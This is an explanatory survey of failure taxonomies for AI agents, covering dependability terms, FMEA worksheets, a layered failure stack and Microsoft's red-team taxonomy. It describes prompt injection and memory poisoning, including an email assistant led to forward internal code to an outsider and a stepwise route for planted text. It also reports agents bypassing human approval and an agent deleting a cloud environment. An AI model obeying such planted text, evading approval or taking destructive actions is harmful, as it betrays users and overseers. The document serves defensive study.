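# Failure taxonomies for generative and agentic AI: how faults spread from the model through the reasoning loop to tools

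## How an agent works and what a failure taxonomy describes

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result before choosing the next. One request can set off hundreds of passes through this loop, and a wrong final result may be caused by a fault many steps earlier, in the model or in something attached to it. A failure taxonomy for agents classifies the ways these systems go wrong. The simplest taxonomies only name the kinds of failure, while layered ones also identify where a failure began (the model, the loop, the memory, a tool or the surrounding software) and how it reached the result.

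### The parts of an agent and one round of the loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. The model is the trained network that turns input text into output text. It keeps no record of earlier calls, so whatever it needs for the next step must be in its context, which consists of the instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and tool results sent with that call. The context window is the maximum length for each call.

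Memory is text that the agent stores outside the context, often in files, and reads back later, perhaps in a different session. Tools are the programs and services the agent uses to read from the world, such as a search, or to change it, such as a payment service that moves money. The planner is often not a separate program. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model updates its task plan by calling a tool made for that purpose (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The harness is the ordinary software around all these parts. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it to include the loop itself, the tools, context management and the guardrails.

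In Codex, the harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which ends the turn and hands control back to the user. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed rather than this final message.

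A mistaken tool result therefore stays in the context like any other, and the model reads it again at every later step. When the context grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a procedure called compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later.

### Fault, error and failure

People use "fault", "error" and "failure" loosely, but tracing a problem to its source requires stricter definitions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides them for dependability engineering, the study of when a computing service deserves trust. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized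 cause" of an error.

The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter because identifying a fault requires a judgment about what caused an error, and two competent people may judge the same evidence differently. By contrast, an engineer can in principle find an error by inspecting the system's state, and a user can observe a failure. Even failures can be disputed, however, since a system may do exactly what its written specification requires and still not do what its users need.

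A fault in one component can cause errors in another. When a dormant fault in component A becomes active, it produces an error, which further computation turns into other errors. A fails when one of these errors reaches the service it delivers to component B. For B, that failure is an external fault, which produces an error in B. Whether an event is called a failure or a fault therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. If an order database returns a wrong record, the database has failed, but for the agent that reads the record, the same event is a fault.

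Many errors never cause a failure. A later step may overwrite the wrong value, nothing may use it, or a redundant check may catch it. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent while it is present but undetected, and a failure unsignaled when no warning accompanies it. Agents are prone to latent errors that lead to unsignaled failures.

### An invented run: one refund, two orders

The following run is invented. An online shop has an agent with an order-lookup tool, a payment tool and a memory file.

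1. A customer asks for a refund on one order, the headphones she sent back last week.
2. The agent calls the lookup tool with her email address. The tool returns two orders for headphones: order 1182, for €60, with the status "returned", and order 1128, for €90, with the status "delivered".
3. The model picks order 1128, the wrong one.
4. The agent writes a note to its memory file that the customer's returned order is 1128.
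5. The agent calls the payment tool with that number. The tool refunds €90 and returns "success".
6. The agent reports to the customer that her refund has gone through.

The failure happens at step 5, when the agent pays out money for goods that the customer still has. The error enters the context at step 3 as a wrong order number, and step 4 copies it to a place where it will remain after the run ends. The fault is harder to identify. One engineer may blame the model's weakness at telling similar records apart, and another may blame the harness for allowing the payment without comparing the order's status with the request. A third might say that the lookup tool should never return every order under an email address. Anthropic suggests that a harness can require the user's confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse. A confirmation prompt showing "order 1128, €90" would have given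 the customer a chance to stop the payment, but it would not have fixed whatever went wrong at step 3.

The final message shows no sign of the error and could have been word for word the same if the model had picked the right order. The payment tool returned "success" because 1128 was a valid order and the refund did go through. An accountant who finds the mismatch a week later learns that a failure occurred, but not where it started. The same wrong refund and message would have followed from other faults that each need a different repair: the database swapping the two statuses, an old note in memory already naming order 1128, or compaction removing the status field before the model made its choice.

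To tell them apart, an investigator needs the trajectory, the recorded sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. However, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its conclusion, so the reason given at step 3 may not be the real one. The trajectory of a single run may also be too short. If the customer complains the next day, a new run may begin by reading the note from step 4. The new trajectory would include the false fact from the start but not the model's choice between two orders.

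### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers were listing the ways a system can fail long before anyone built an agent. Their standard procedure, failure mode and effects analysis or FMEA, dates from the late 1950s, when reliability engineers worked it out for military equipment. A failure mode is one recognisable way in which a part or a system fails. The current international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), describes a systematic method for identifying such modes together with their effects, both local and global. In practice a team goes through the system part by part and fills in a worksheet. For the refund agent, part of one might look like this:

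| Part | Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the result | How someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool | Returns several orders for one request | Ambiguous context | Possible refund of the wrong order | Count the orders returned |
| Model | Picks the wrong order | Wrong number in the context | Wrong refund | Compare order status with the request before paying |
| Memory | Stores the wrong number | False note for later runs | Repeated wrong answers or refunds | Compare notes with the order database |
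| Payment tool | Executes a valid call for the wrong order | None; returns "success" | Customer receives the wrong sum | Match refunds against returned goods |

Teams then usually rate each row for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and start work on the worst. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company Reins AI, changed the ratings to severity, probability and breadth of exposure and applied them to problems that monitors flagged while an agent system was running. They tested an early-stage system for an auditing task, with known defects in how its stages fitted together. Across 220 runs on synthetic documents, fixed rules sent 10,210 findings of marginal severity to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. But the monitors could not distinguish runs with deliberately planted document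 errors from clean runs, because the defects between the stages hid the errors' effects. This is one immature system, but the result suggests that a check in the last column of such a worksheet may look adequate and still detect nothing while there is a larger fault upstream of it.

Pan and colleagues adapt the procedure to AI systems and keep its basic questions: how the system can fail, what causes each failure, how someone could detect it, and which controls would prevent or limit it. They also give an example that a part-by-part worksheet handles badly. A maintenance assistant retrieves outdated maintenance instructions, the language model presents them as current, and a technician follows them. No component appears to have failed in isolation. The problem arises in the handovers between components, which a worksheet organized by part has no natural place to record.

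### What a taxonomy may sort by

The first lists of AI failures appeared before agents were common and dealt with machine-learning models and the attacks on them. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a joint effort of Microsoft and Harvard, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) named eleven intentional failures, such as an attacker contaminating training data or copying a model by querying it, and six unintended ones, such as a system failing when conditions differ from those of its tests. They wanted a common vocabulary for developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers, and they noted that seven of the eleven attacks break no access rule in the traditional sense, because the attacker sends queries or data like any other user. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which the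 company had built with the non-profit research organisation MITRE and eleven other organisations. The matrix arranged attackers' techniques in the format of ATT&CK, a catalogue that security analysts already used. Its second version came out in spring 2021 under the name MITRE ATLAS (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report a move to monthly releases and wider coverage of agents.

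Whether someone meant to cause the failure is only one basis for sorting. Avižienis and colleagues classify each fault from eight viewpoints, including whether it arose during development or use, inside or outside the system, and with or without malice. Each viewpoint has two options, which gives 256 combinations, of which they considered 31 likely. Taxonomies of agent failures mostly use one or more of five bases: place, mechanism, stage, responsibility and effect.

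Sorting by place shows the part or level where a failure arose. Pan and colleagues use four levels: technical components, the operational loop, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents together with its governance. A severe incident can span all four. Failures can also be sorted by effect. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy for agents separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. This helps people decide how much a failure matters and who should deal with it, but is less useful for repairs, because the €90 refund has the same effect whether the model or the database was at fault.

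*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) labels each failure by its mechanism (what went wrong), the stage of the work, the capability involved (such as reasoning or carrying out actions), and whether the agent, outside conditions or a mixture of both is mainly responsible. The paper uses a failed tool call to show why separate labels are needed. If the agent made up a wrong argument for the call, the agent is responsible. If the request was valid but the outside service was down, outside conditions are responsible. If the service returned malformed data and the agent also failed to check it, the label may be "mixed". All three cases have the same stage and capability and roughly the same visible symptom, but each needs a repair in a different place.

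Any such scheme needs a rule for failures that span several steps. Li and colleagues assign a failure to the stage where the responsible defect was introduced, if there is evidence for it, and otherwise to the stage where the defect first became observable. In the refund run, this rule gives step 3 if the trajectory is available and step 5 if only the payment records are. The same failure can therefore get a different label depending on how much evidence is available.

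### Measuring agreement between labellers

If two people read the same trajectory and choose different labels, counts built on those labels mean little. The obvious measure, the share of cases on which they agree, flatters them, because some agreement comes about by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each person had assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

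Suppose two people sort the same 100 failed runs into "model" and "tool" and agree on 84 of them. If each uses "model" 60 times and "tool" 40 times, chance alone would give agreement of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.67. If each uses "model" 90 times instead, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about 0.11. Raw agreement is 84 per cent in both cases, but in the second it is barely higher than chance because both people label most runs "model".

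Agreement on how to label agent failures depends heavily on the coding instructions. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and different readings of the finer categories. After they rewrote their codebook and boundary rules, a second person who could not see the earlier labels coded 150 failures from the software platform GitHub and 80 from research papers. Kappa then ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the label and the source. These values are respectable for this kind of judgement, but they still leave many individual cases in dispute.

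Kappa measures only agreement between labellers, who could agree on the wrong origin. This would happen in the refund run if the order database had swapped the two statuses and both labellers read no further than the model's choice at step 3.

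## The eleven-layer failure stack, from hardware to agent

*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) describes a "failure stack" of eleven layers, with the computer hardware at the bottom and the agent at the top. An investigator who doesn't look below the model will record a failing memory chip as a model error. Lin and Zhang both come from industrial engineering and maintenance, and they take their examples from railways, power grids, hospitals, factories and buildings. An AI system in these settings may include a sensor on a train or the battery of an inspection robot.

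### The layers

| Domain | Layer | Function | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 1. Hardware | Processors, memory, storage and the links between them | A bit in memory flips |
| | 2. Power and energy | Stable electricity for the hardware | The voltage dips and a controller resets |
| | 3. System software | Operating system, drivers, firmware | A graphics driver crashes |
| | 4. AI frameworks | Software libraries for building and running models | Two library versions conflict |
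| Core intelligence | 5. Models | Turning inputs into predictions, decisions or text | The model states something false |
| | 6. Data | Collecting, labelling and storing inputs | Labels are wrong, or inputs drift over time |
| Operational | 7. Applications | Connecting the model to users and workflows | An interface to another program goes offline |
| | 8. Execution | Scheduling the computing work in real time | Answers arrive too late |
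| | 9. Monitoring | Logs, alerts and detection of drift | Logging stops and nobody notices |
| | 10. Learning | Retraining and adapting after release | A retrained model forgets rare cases |
| Agentic | 11. AI agent | Reasoning, planning and coordination | Agents work towards conflicting goals |

Memory and tools, two of the main parts of an agent, have no layer of their own. Lin and Zhang put memory integrity under data. For tools, they put the rules of use under frameworks, and the interfaces, permissions and approval steps under applications. In the refund run, a database that swapped the two order statuses would be a layer 6 fault, and a missing confirmation prompt a layer 7 fault.

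### How a fault spreads through the stack

Lin and Zhang describe three patterns of propagation. In a bottom-up cascade, a disturbance low in the stack rises to higher layers. In their example, a badly calibrated vibration sensor on a railway bogie, the wheeled frame under a carriage, feeds noisy readings into the data layer (6). The model (5) then predicts defects that do not exist, and the maintenance application (7) reschedules trains for no reason. The first step in this example goes down from layer 6 to layer 5, so the numbering is not a strict order of dependence. In the companion chapter *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) argue that upward cascades are probably more common because higher functions depend on lower ones. But they also list mapping these dependencies as an open research problem. Without such a map, the stack shows where a fault might start but not which way it will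 spread.

One experiment followed faults from hardware to agent. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, picked one of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at random and flipped two bits in it. Common error correction in graphics processors can repair only one flipped bit. The damaged weight stayed in place for the whole run, while the tools and surrounding software remained intact. The team made 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault. The average loss was modest. On a smart-home benchmark, the main model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent.

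Earlier studies, including Huang, Di and Li's *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), mostly examined such faults only as far as the model's output. Rubey and colleagues followed them through the loop to see what agents did with a corrupted output. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, agents still completed the task in 3.3 to 25.9 per cent of the runs with a malformed tool call, depending on the model. Some checked whether the intended change had taken effect and, when it had not, called the tool again. Agents never recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its output limit. Other faults produced fluent text and a valid tool call that contained an error, such as a wrong number.

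A single fault can also weaken security. The team took one that had let a prompt injection (text the agent reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction) succeed, and replayed it across the whole benchmark. The attacks' success rate rose from 31 to 43 per cent, while the agent did its ordinary tasks as well as before. Across all the random faults, attack success hardly changed, so this fault was unusually harmful. The experiment gives no estimate of how often two-bit faults occur in practice.

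A top-down cascade starts with decisions at the agent layer. In Lin and Zhang's example, autonomous agents (layer 11) bid in an electricity market. Each bids sensibly for itself, but together they overload the control applications (layer 7) and destabilize the physical grid. Lin and Zhang assign the grid to layer 2, which they define as the electricity supply of the AI's own hardware, but in this example the grid is what the agents trade on. The stack has no separate layer for the outside world an agent acts on, which is where a failure like the €90 refund happens.

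Agents have put pressure on the systems below them. In *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub reported that it began expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025, and that by February 2026 it had to design for thirty times its scale. The main reason was a rapid rise in software development by agents. This is an example of stress rather than a traced cascade, because heavy use can strain a service even when no agent makes a bad decision.

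In a feedback loop, a system's output returns to it as input. Lin and Zhang imagine a hospital that retrains a generative model on the model's own outputs (layer 10). This brings bias into the data (layer 6), which makes the model worse (layer 5). Diagnostic errors then accumulate until clinicians lose trust in the system (layer 11).

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this loop in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real radiology reports and had it write synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic reports alone, and repeated the procedure for four generations. The vocabulary of the reports fell from 12,078 distinct words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled output. Across the study, the rate of falsely reassuring reports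 tripled to 40 per cent. Training on only synthetic data is an extreme case. Mixing in real records and filtering the synthetic ones for quality preserved diversity, but generating more synthetic data did not prevent the collapse.

The examples in Lin and Zhang's chapter are short illustrative scenarios without logs or named operators, so they show that a route through the layers is conceivable but not that it is common. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) studied documented failures of agents in production and found that 82 per cent involved more than one layer. This supports the general claim that failures spread, but their four layers are the single agent, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and the whole automated fleet. The figure is therefore not evidence for any particular route from hardware or power to the agent.

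### The same layer in three kinds of system

Lin and Zhang compare three kinds of AI. Conventional AI classifies, predicts or optimizes, generative AI produces open-ended text, images or code, and agentic AI adds planning, memory and action. All three have the same layers, but the layers tend to fail differently in each. In the model layer, for example, a conventional classifier may misread vibrations caused by rare weather, a generative model may invent a treatment recommendation, and an agent's model may reason its way to a bad plan.

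The data layer changes even more. The main data faults in conventional systems are broken pipelines and wrong labels, while in generative systems the main fault is bias in text collected from the web. Agents partly select and produce their own data, such as the false note in the refund agent's memory. Monitoring in conventional systems often means limited logging. In generative systems it has to catch toxic or false content, and in agents it must also show whether the system is still pursuing its user's goal.

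Each layer has a prominence rating from 1 to 5. In conventional AI, models, data and applications score highest, with 4 each. In generative AI, models and data reach 5. In agentic AI, all seven layers from models to the agent score 5, so the ratings give an engineer little help in deciding where to look first. The ratings reflect how much attention a layer has typically received in reliability work, not how often it fails. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks or tool calls in which a failure could have occurred. Pan and colleagues point out that people rarely record exposure for AI systems.

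### Awareness mapping

The second half of the chapter concerns the people who run these systems. Awareness mapping scores individuals or organizations on 47 areas of reliability study, such as the analysis of memory errors, the detection of data drift and the safe reversal of a bad retraining. Each area the respondent knows is worth one point, and the total gives one of five levels:

| Points | Level |
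|---|---|
| 0–9 | Unaware |
| 10–19 | Fragmented awareness |
| 20–29 | Emerging multi-layer awareness |
| 30–39 | Proactive systemic awareness |
| 40–47 | Comprehensive cross-layer reliability |

Lin and Zhang acknowledge that the score measures breadth, not depth of knowledge or quality of practice. They tried it during invited keynote talks and show results from two 2025 conferences, one on maintenance in Rovinj, Croatia, and one on transport systems in Lisbon. Engineers, managers and researchers in the audience marked which of the 47 issues they had considered in their work. Most marked fewer than 20, and very few marked more than 30. Audience members readily recognized overfitting (a model fitting its training data too closely to work well on new cases), noisy data and application downtime. Far fewer had considered unstable power, slow execution or drift in systems that keep learning.

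This evidence is plausible but weak. The text omits the number of participants, and people at two specialist conferences may not resemble those who build or run AI agents. The exercise also relied entirely on self-reports. A low score does not necessarily indicate a blind spot, because a manager who rents a model over the internet may have little reason to study the thermal aging of processors.

A larger gap in the list is that all 47 numbered areas come from conventional AI. Sixteen belong to the four foundational layers, and none belongs to the agent layer. Someone could therefore score 47, and reach a level that supposedly includes agentic risks, without having thought about agents. Lin and Zhang also report that participants rarely recognized risks from coordination between agents, but a score based on these areas cannot show that. They describe the list as an extensible baseline and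 name possible additions, including tests of whether an agent's goals match its users' intentions and stress tests with several agents.

### Reasoning, planning and coordination in one layer

The stack has four layers for the machinery beneath the model but only one, layer 11, for most of what makes a system an agent. A flawed plan and a conflict between two agents both belong to that layer, although a developer would repair them in different places. Pan and colleagues do almost the opposite, using only one of their four levels for the model, the data pipeline and the serving infrastructure. Their loop level covers whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, and their conduct level covers whether its actions stayed within what it was authorized to do. The refund agent's failure to compare the order's status with the request would be a fault in the loop. Paying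 out more than its permitted limit would have been a failure of conduct.

The boundary between layers 5 and 11 is also unclear. Lin and Zhang list reasoning errors under models but make reasoning a function of the agent layer, and they place goal-alignment checks in both. Two people could therefore agree on what happened when the refund agent picked order 1128 and still label the failure differently.

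Real incidents also lead to disputes over which layer was at fault. In December 2025, an Amazon service for tracking cloud costs went down. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's coding agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment, which would be a layer 11 failure. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, which would be a layer 7 failure. Both accounts could be true if the agent chose a destructive action that the permissions allowed. The stack includes no rule for deciding which layer to assign the fault to in such cases.

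### Causes that the trajectory does not contain

The best argument for the stack is that it includes causes an investigator cannot see in a trajectory. A trajectory does not normally show which server handled a request, or whether a compiler bug changed the model's choice of the next word. Someone who classifies failures from trajectories alone will tend to blame the model or the agent for such faults. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which draws on 150 production incidents, similarly criticizes studies of agent teams for leaving out retrieval, tool integration and mismatched data types between components. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of faults reported in agent software, also includes faults in the execution environment.

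Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) documents such a case. In August and September 2025, users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers, and engineers eventually found three infrastructure bugs. One sent requests to servers configured for a longer context window. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised that to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes excluded the most probable next token, and its behaviour depended on whether debugging tools were on.

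These faults belong roughly to the execution, system software and framework layers, but they looked to users like a worse model. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The loop's ability to repair errors helped some of the agents with damaged weights, but it can also make faults harder to detect.

A bug in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, affected the loop more directly. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the harness was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. An investigator who saw only the trajectory might well call this poor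 planning. A saved trajectory could even contain all the earlier reasoning, because the bug removed it only from the model's input on the next call.

Finding such a fault requires evidence from the layer where it arose. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause, even though it could inspect its own code. A customer who reaches a model only through an interface cannot examine the supplier's processors, compilers or routing, and so can use the lower layers mainly as a list of questions to ask the supplier.

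## Microsoft's red-team taxonomy and security flaws sorted by layer

A company can also look for weaknesses by attacking its own agent, which security staff call red teaming. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of the failures it had found or expected in agents, and released a second version in June 2026. Both versions mainly cover what an attacker can do through an agent's inputs, memory and tools, and leave out most of the underlying system.

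### Version 1: 27 failure modes in four groups

Microsoft's red team catalogued failures from its own attacks on the company's agents, refined the list with other groups at Microsoft, and interviewed outside developers. The white paper describes the work as a failure mode and effects analysis of current agents and those Microsoft expected in future. It separates failure modes from their effects, as that procedure requires. It lists eight effects, including denial of service and incorrect decisions, and gives the possible effects of each novel mode and the kinds of system most at risk. It doesn't rate the modes for severity, frequency or difficulty of detection, so teams using the taxonomy must decide for themselves where to start.

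| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6 modes, such as an attacker adding a malicious agent to a team of agents | 4 modes, such as a scheduling agent favouring users in one country |
| Existing | 10 modes, such as prompt injection, memory poisoning and excessive permissions | 7 modes, such as hallucination and misinterpreted instructions |

Microsoft's taxonomy divides failure modes in two ways. The first is by whether a mode is novel or existing. Novel modes occur only in agents, while existing modes also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more harmful in agents. The second is by whether the failure compromises the system or harms people.

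The team expected all six novel security modes to appear in systems with several agents, so a lone refund agent mostly faces the existing ones. The white paper singles out one of these, prompt injection, as potentially the most significant mode of all. Any agent that reads outside material is exposed to prompt injection, which can lead to many of the other failures.

The taxonomy leaves out failures that an agent inherits from its model, unless the agent adds something new to them. It also helps little with ordinary mistakes. In the invented refund run, the agent refunded €90 for the wrong order. The closest modes are hallucination and misinterpretation of instructions, but neither fits well because the agent picked a real order and understood the request. The run fits one of the eight effects, incorrect decision-making, better than any of the 27 modes.

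### An email assistant with a poisoned memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into an agent's memory to influence its later actions. For a case study led by Giorgio Severi, Microsoft's team built an email assistant on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant had tools for searching and writing to its long-term memory, and it decided for itself what to remember. It could answer an email, ignore it or notify the user.

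The team first sent an email with a planted instruction to forward correspondence about internal code to an outside address. It then sent 30 test emails, ten for each of the three actions. All ten that called for an answer were about internal code.

The attack succeeded on four of those ten. In the other six cases, the assistant answered without looking at its memory. When the team changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to encourage the assistant to search its memory before answering, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80 per cent. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a test of its ordinary work would not have revealed the attack.

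These rates are rough. With ten emails, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first rate runs from about 12 to 74 per cent, and the team tested only one model. The six misses occurred because the assistant failed to use its memory, not because a defence stopped the attack. A change that would normally make an assistant better informed also made this one easier to exploit, so developers who improve an agent's memory need to repeat their security tests.

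Microsoft recommends requiring outside validation for every memory update, restricting which components can access the memory, and controlling the format of its contents. The white paper also recommends checking retrieved notes before they influence an action.

### How planted text reaches a later session

The attack on the email assistant combined two failure modes, because the text arrived by prompt injection and persisted through memory poisoning. In general terms, the route looks like this:

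1. The agent reads an email, web page or document from someone with no authority over it, and the text enters the context.
2. The model treats part of the text as an instruction or an established fact and saves it to memory.
3. The session ends, and the context disappears. The note remains.
4. In a later session, an unrelated request leads the agent to search its memory, and the harness adds the note to the new context.
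5. The model follows the note when it chooses a tool or fills in the details of a call.

Every step can look normal. An email assistant is supposed to read messages from strangers, save useful facts and consult them later. The final tool call can be valid and within the agent's permissions. But the agent now gives an outsider's text the same authority as its own notes. The text's origin is clear at step 1 but may be lost by step 4, unless the memory stores where each note came from.

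In dependability engineering terms, the planted text is an external fault and the saved note is a latent error, which may stay harmless for weeks. A monitor that checks one step at a time has little to flag. Even a monitor that checks a whole session will cover either the planting or the harmful call, but not both. The false order number in the refund run spread through memory in the same way, without any attacker.

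Companies already try to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that attempted this. The prompts came from 31 real businesses promoting themselves, which had hidden them behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". The researchers counted attempts, whether or not they worked. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Microsoft's Copilot.

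### Version 2: seven added modes

Version 1 was largely a forecast. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for revising it. First, open-source agents had spread quickly. OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, led to more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours, and an early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Second, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, had become common, and the public catalogue of software flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. Third, agents that operate a computer through its screen had come into everyday use. Fourth, the red team had spent a year attacking deployed agents. Those attacks confirmed some of the earlier predictions and disproved others, though the post does not list which.

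The third column of this table applies the definitions to the invented refund agent.

| Added mode | Definition | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a plugin or prompt template, carries written instructions that change the agent's behaviour without changing any program code | A parcel-tracking plugin comes with text telling the agent to skip a check |
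| Goal hijacking | Instructions that appear to belong to the task redirect the agent's final goal, without taking over the agent completely | The agent starts to maximize refunds instead of settling claims |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and a coordinating agent accepts the claim unchecked | A support agent passes as the finance agent and gets its higher payment limit |
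| Computer-use visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent | A photo of returned goods contains text that the agent obeys |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later reasoning without triggering a safety control at any step | An early message makes every order look returned |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way these protocols describe tools and trust servers | One connected server changes how the agent uses another server's payment tool |
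| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals internal details, such as its tools, its memory interface or its rules for requesting approval | The agent tells a customer which refunds need approval |

These modes are defined on different bases. A visual attack is defined by its channel, goal hijacking by its effect on the agent's aim, and session contamination by its timing. A tool description with hidden instructions could therefore count as supply chain compromise, MCP abuse and goal hijacking at once. This overlap does little harm when a team is choosing what to test, since it only means that two tests cover similar ground. It matters more when counting failures, because the totals depend on which label each investigator prefers. The post gives no rule for choosing a main label, unlike the codebook of Li and colleagues.

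Bypassing human approval was the failure mode that Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently across the year of tests. Prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent and often occurred together. Version 1 had listed all three as existing modes. Session context contamination was effective and hard to detect, because neither the planted material nor any later step clearly stood out. Detecting it requires analyzing the whole session, which most of the tested systems did not do. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on the disclosure of internal details.

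Microsoft reports these frequencies only in words, such as "very high frequency" for the bypass of human approval. It does not publish the number of systems tested, the number of attempts for each mode or the share that succeeded. Red teams also choose which attacks to try, so a mode may seem common partly because the testers concentrated on it. The findings are good evidence that these failures can happen in deployed agents, which is reason enough to test for them, but they don't establish how often a typical agent fails or how much more common one mode is than another. The email experiment was tiny, but its result of "four out of ten" gives other teams a figure to compare with their own.

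### Four layers for 85 papers

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, sort vulnerabilities mainly by the agent's architecture, which Microsoft's categories do not follow. They screened 743 records, kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, and labelled each by its main attack mechanism. Over three rounds, they merged 23 candidate categories into 13 types of vulnerability and placed these in four layers.

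| Layer | Function | Typical vulnerabilities | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in and interprets input | Prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) | 56 |
| Brain | Reasons, plans and keeps track of goals | Goal hijacking, hidden triggers from training | 35 |
| Action | Calls tools and runs code | Tool manipulation, code injection | 4 |
| Interaction | Exchanges messages with other agents and outside systems | False messages, impersonation | 24 |

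A paper can count towards several layers. The numbers measure what researchers have studied, not where agents fail most often. Hossain and colleagues think input attacks are popular to study partly because they require only access to a model, while studying the action layer requires a working agent with tools. Yet the action layer is where an agent deletes a file or pays out money. The gap may be smaller than 56 to 4, because their table of vulnerabilities lists nine works on flaws in the action layer.

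The survey assigns each vulnerability to the layer where it first arises, so an attack through planted text belongs to perception even if the harm occurs in the action layer days later. That label identifies where the attack enters but gives a developer little help in finding other places to stop it, such as the memory update or the tool call. Hossain and colleagues recognize that attacks can cross layers and write that their tables mark such effects, but the tables show only the primary layer.

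They are also inconsistent about the types of vulnerability. The text has 13, while one table has 15 rows and another has 14. Both tables classify memory poisoning as a brain-layer vulnerability, but the text classifies it as an interaction-layer attack. A second reviewer independently labelled 15 of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 for the type of vulnerability. This agreement is high, but the sample is small, and the result does not settle which layer memory belongs in. Memory is similarly hard to place in Lin and Zhang's stack. One step writes to memory and another reads from it, perhaps in a different session, so memory is both a component in a layer and part of the route between layers.

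### OWASP's list and cascading failures

The non-profit OWASP (2025), best known for its lists of web application security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

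Much of *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) overlaps with Microsoft's taxonomy, but the two are not independent. The OWASP document lists two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team among its expert reviewers, and Microsoft's first white paper lists an earlier OWASP document as related work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. They also categorize some failures differently. For example, OWASP has one entry for poisoned memory and context, whereas Microsoft's second version separates material that persists in memory from material that biases a single session.

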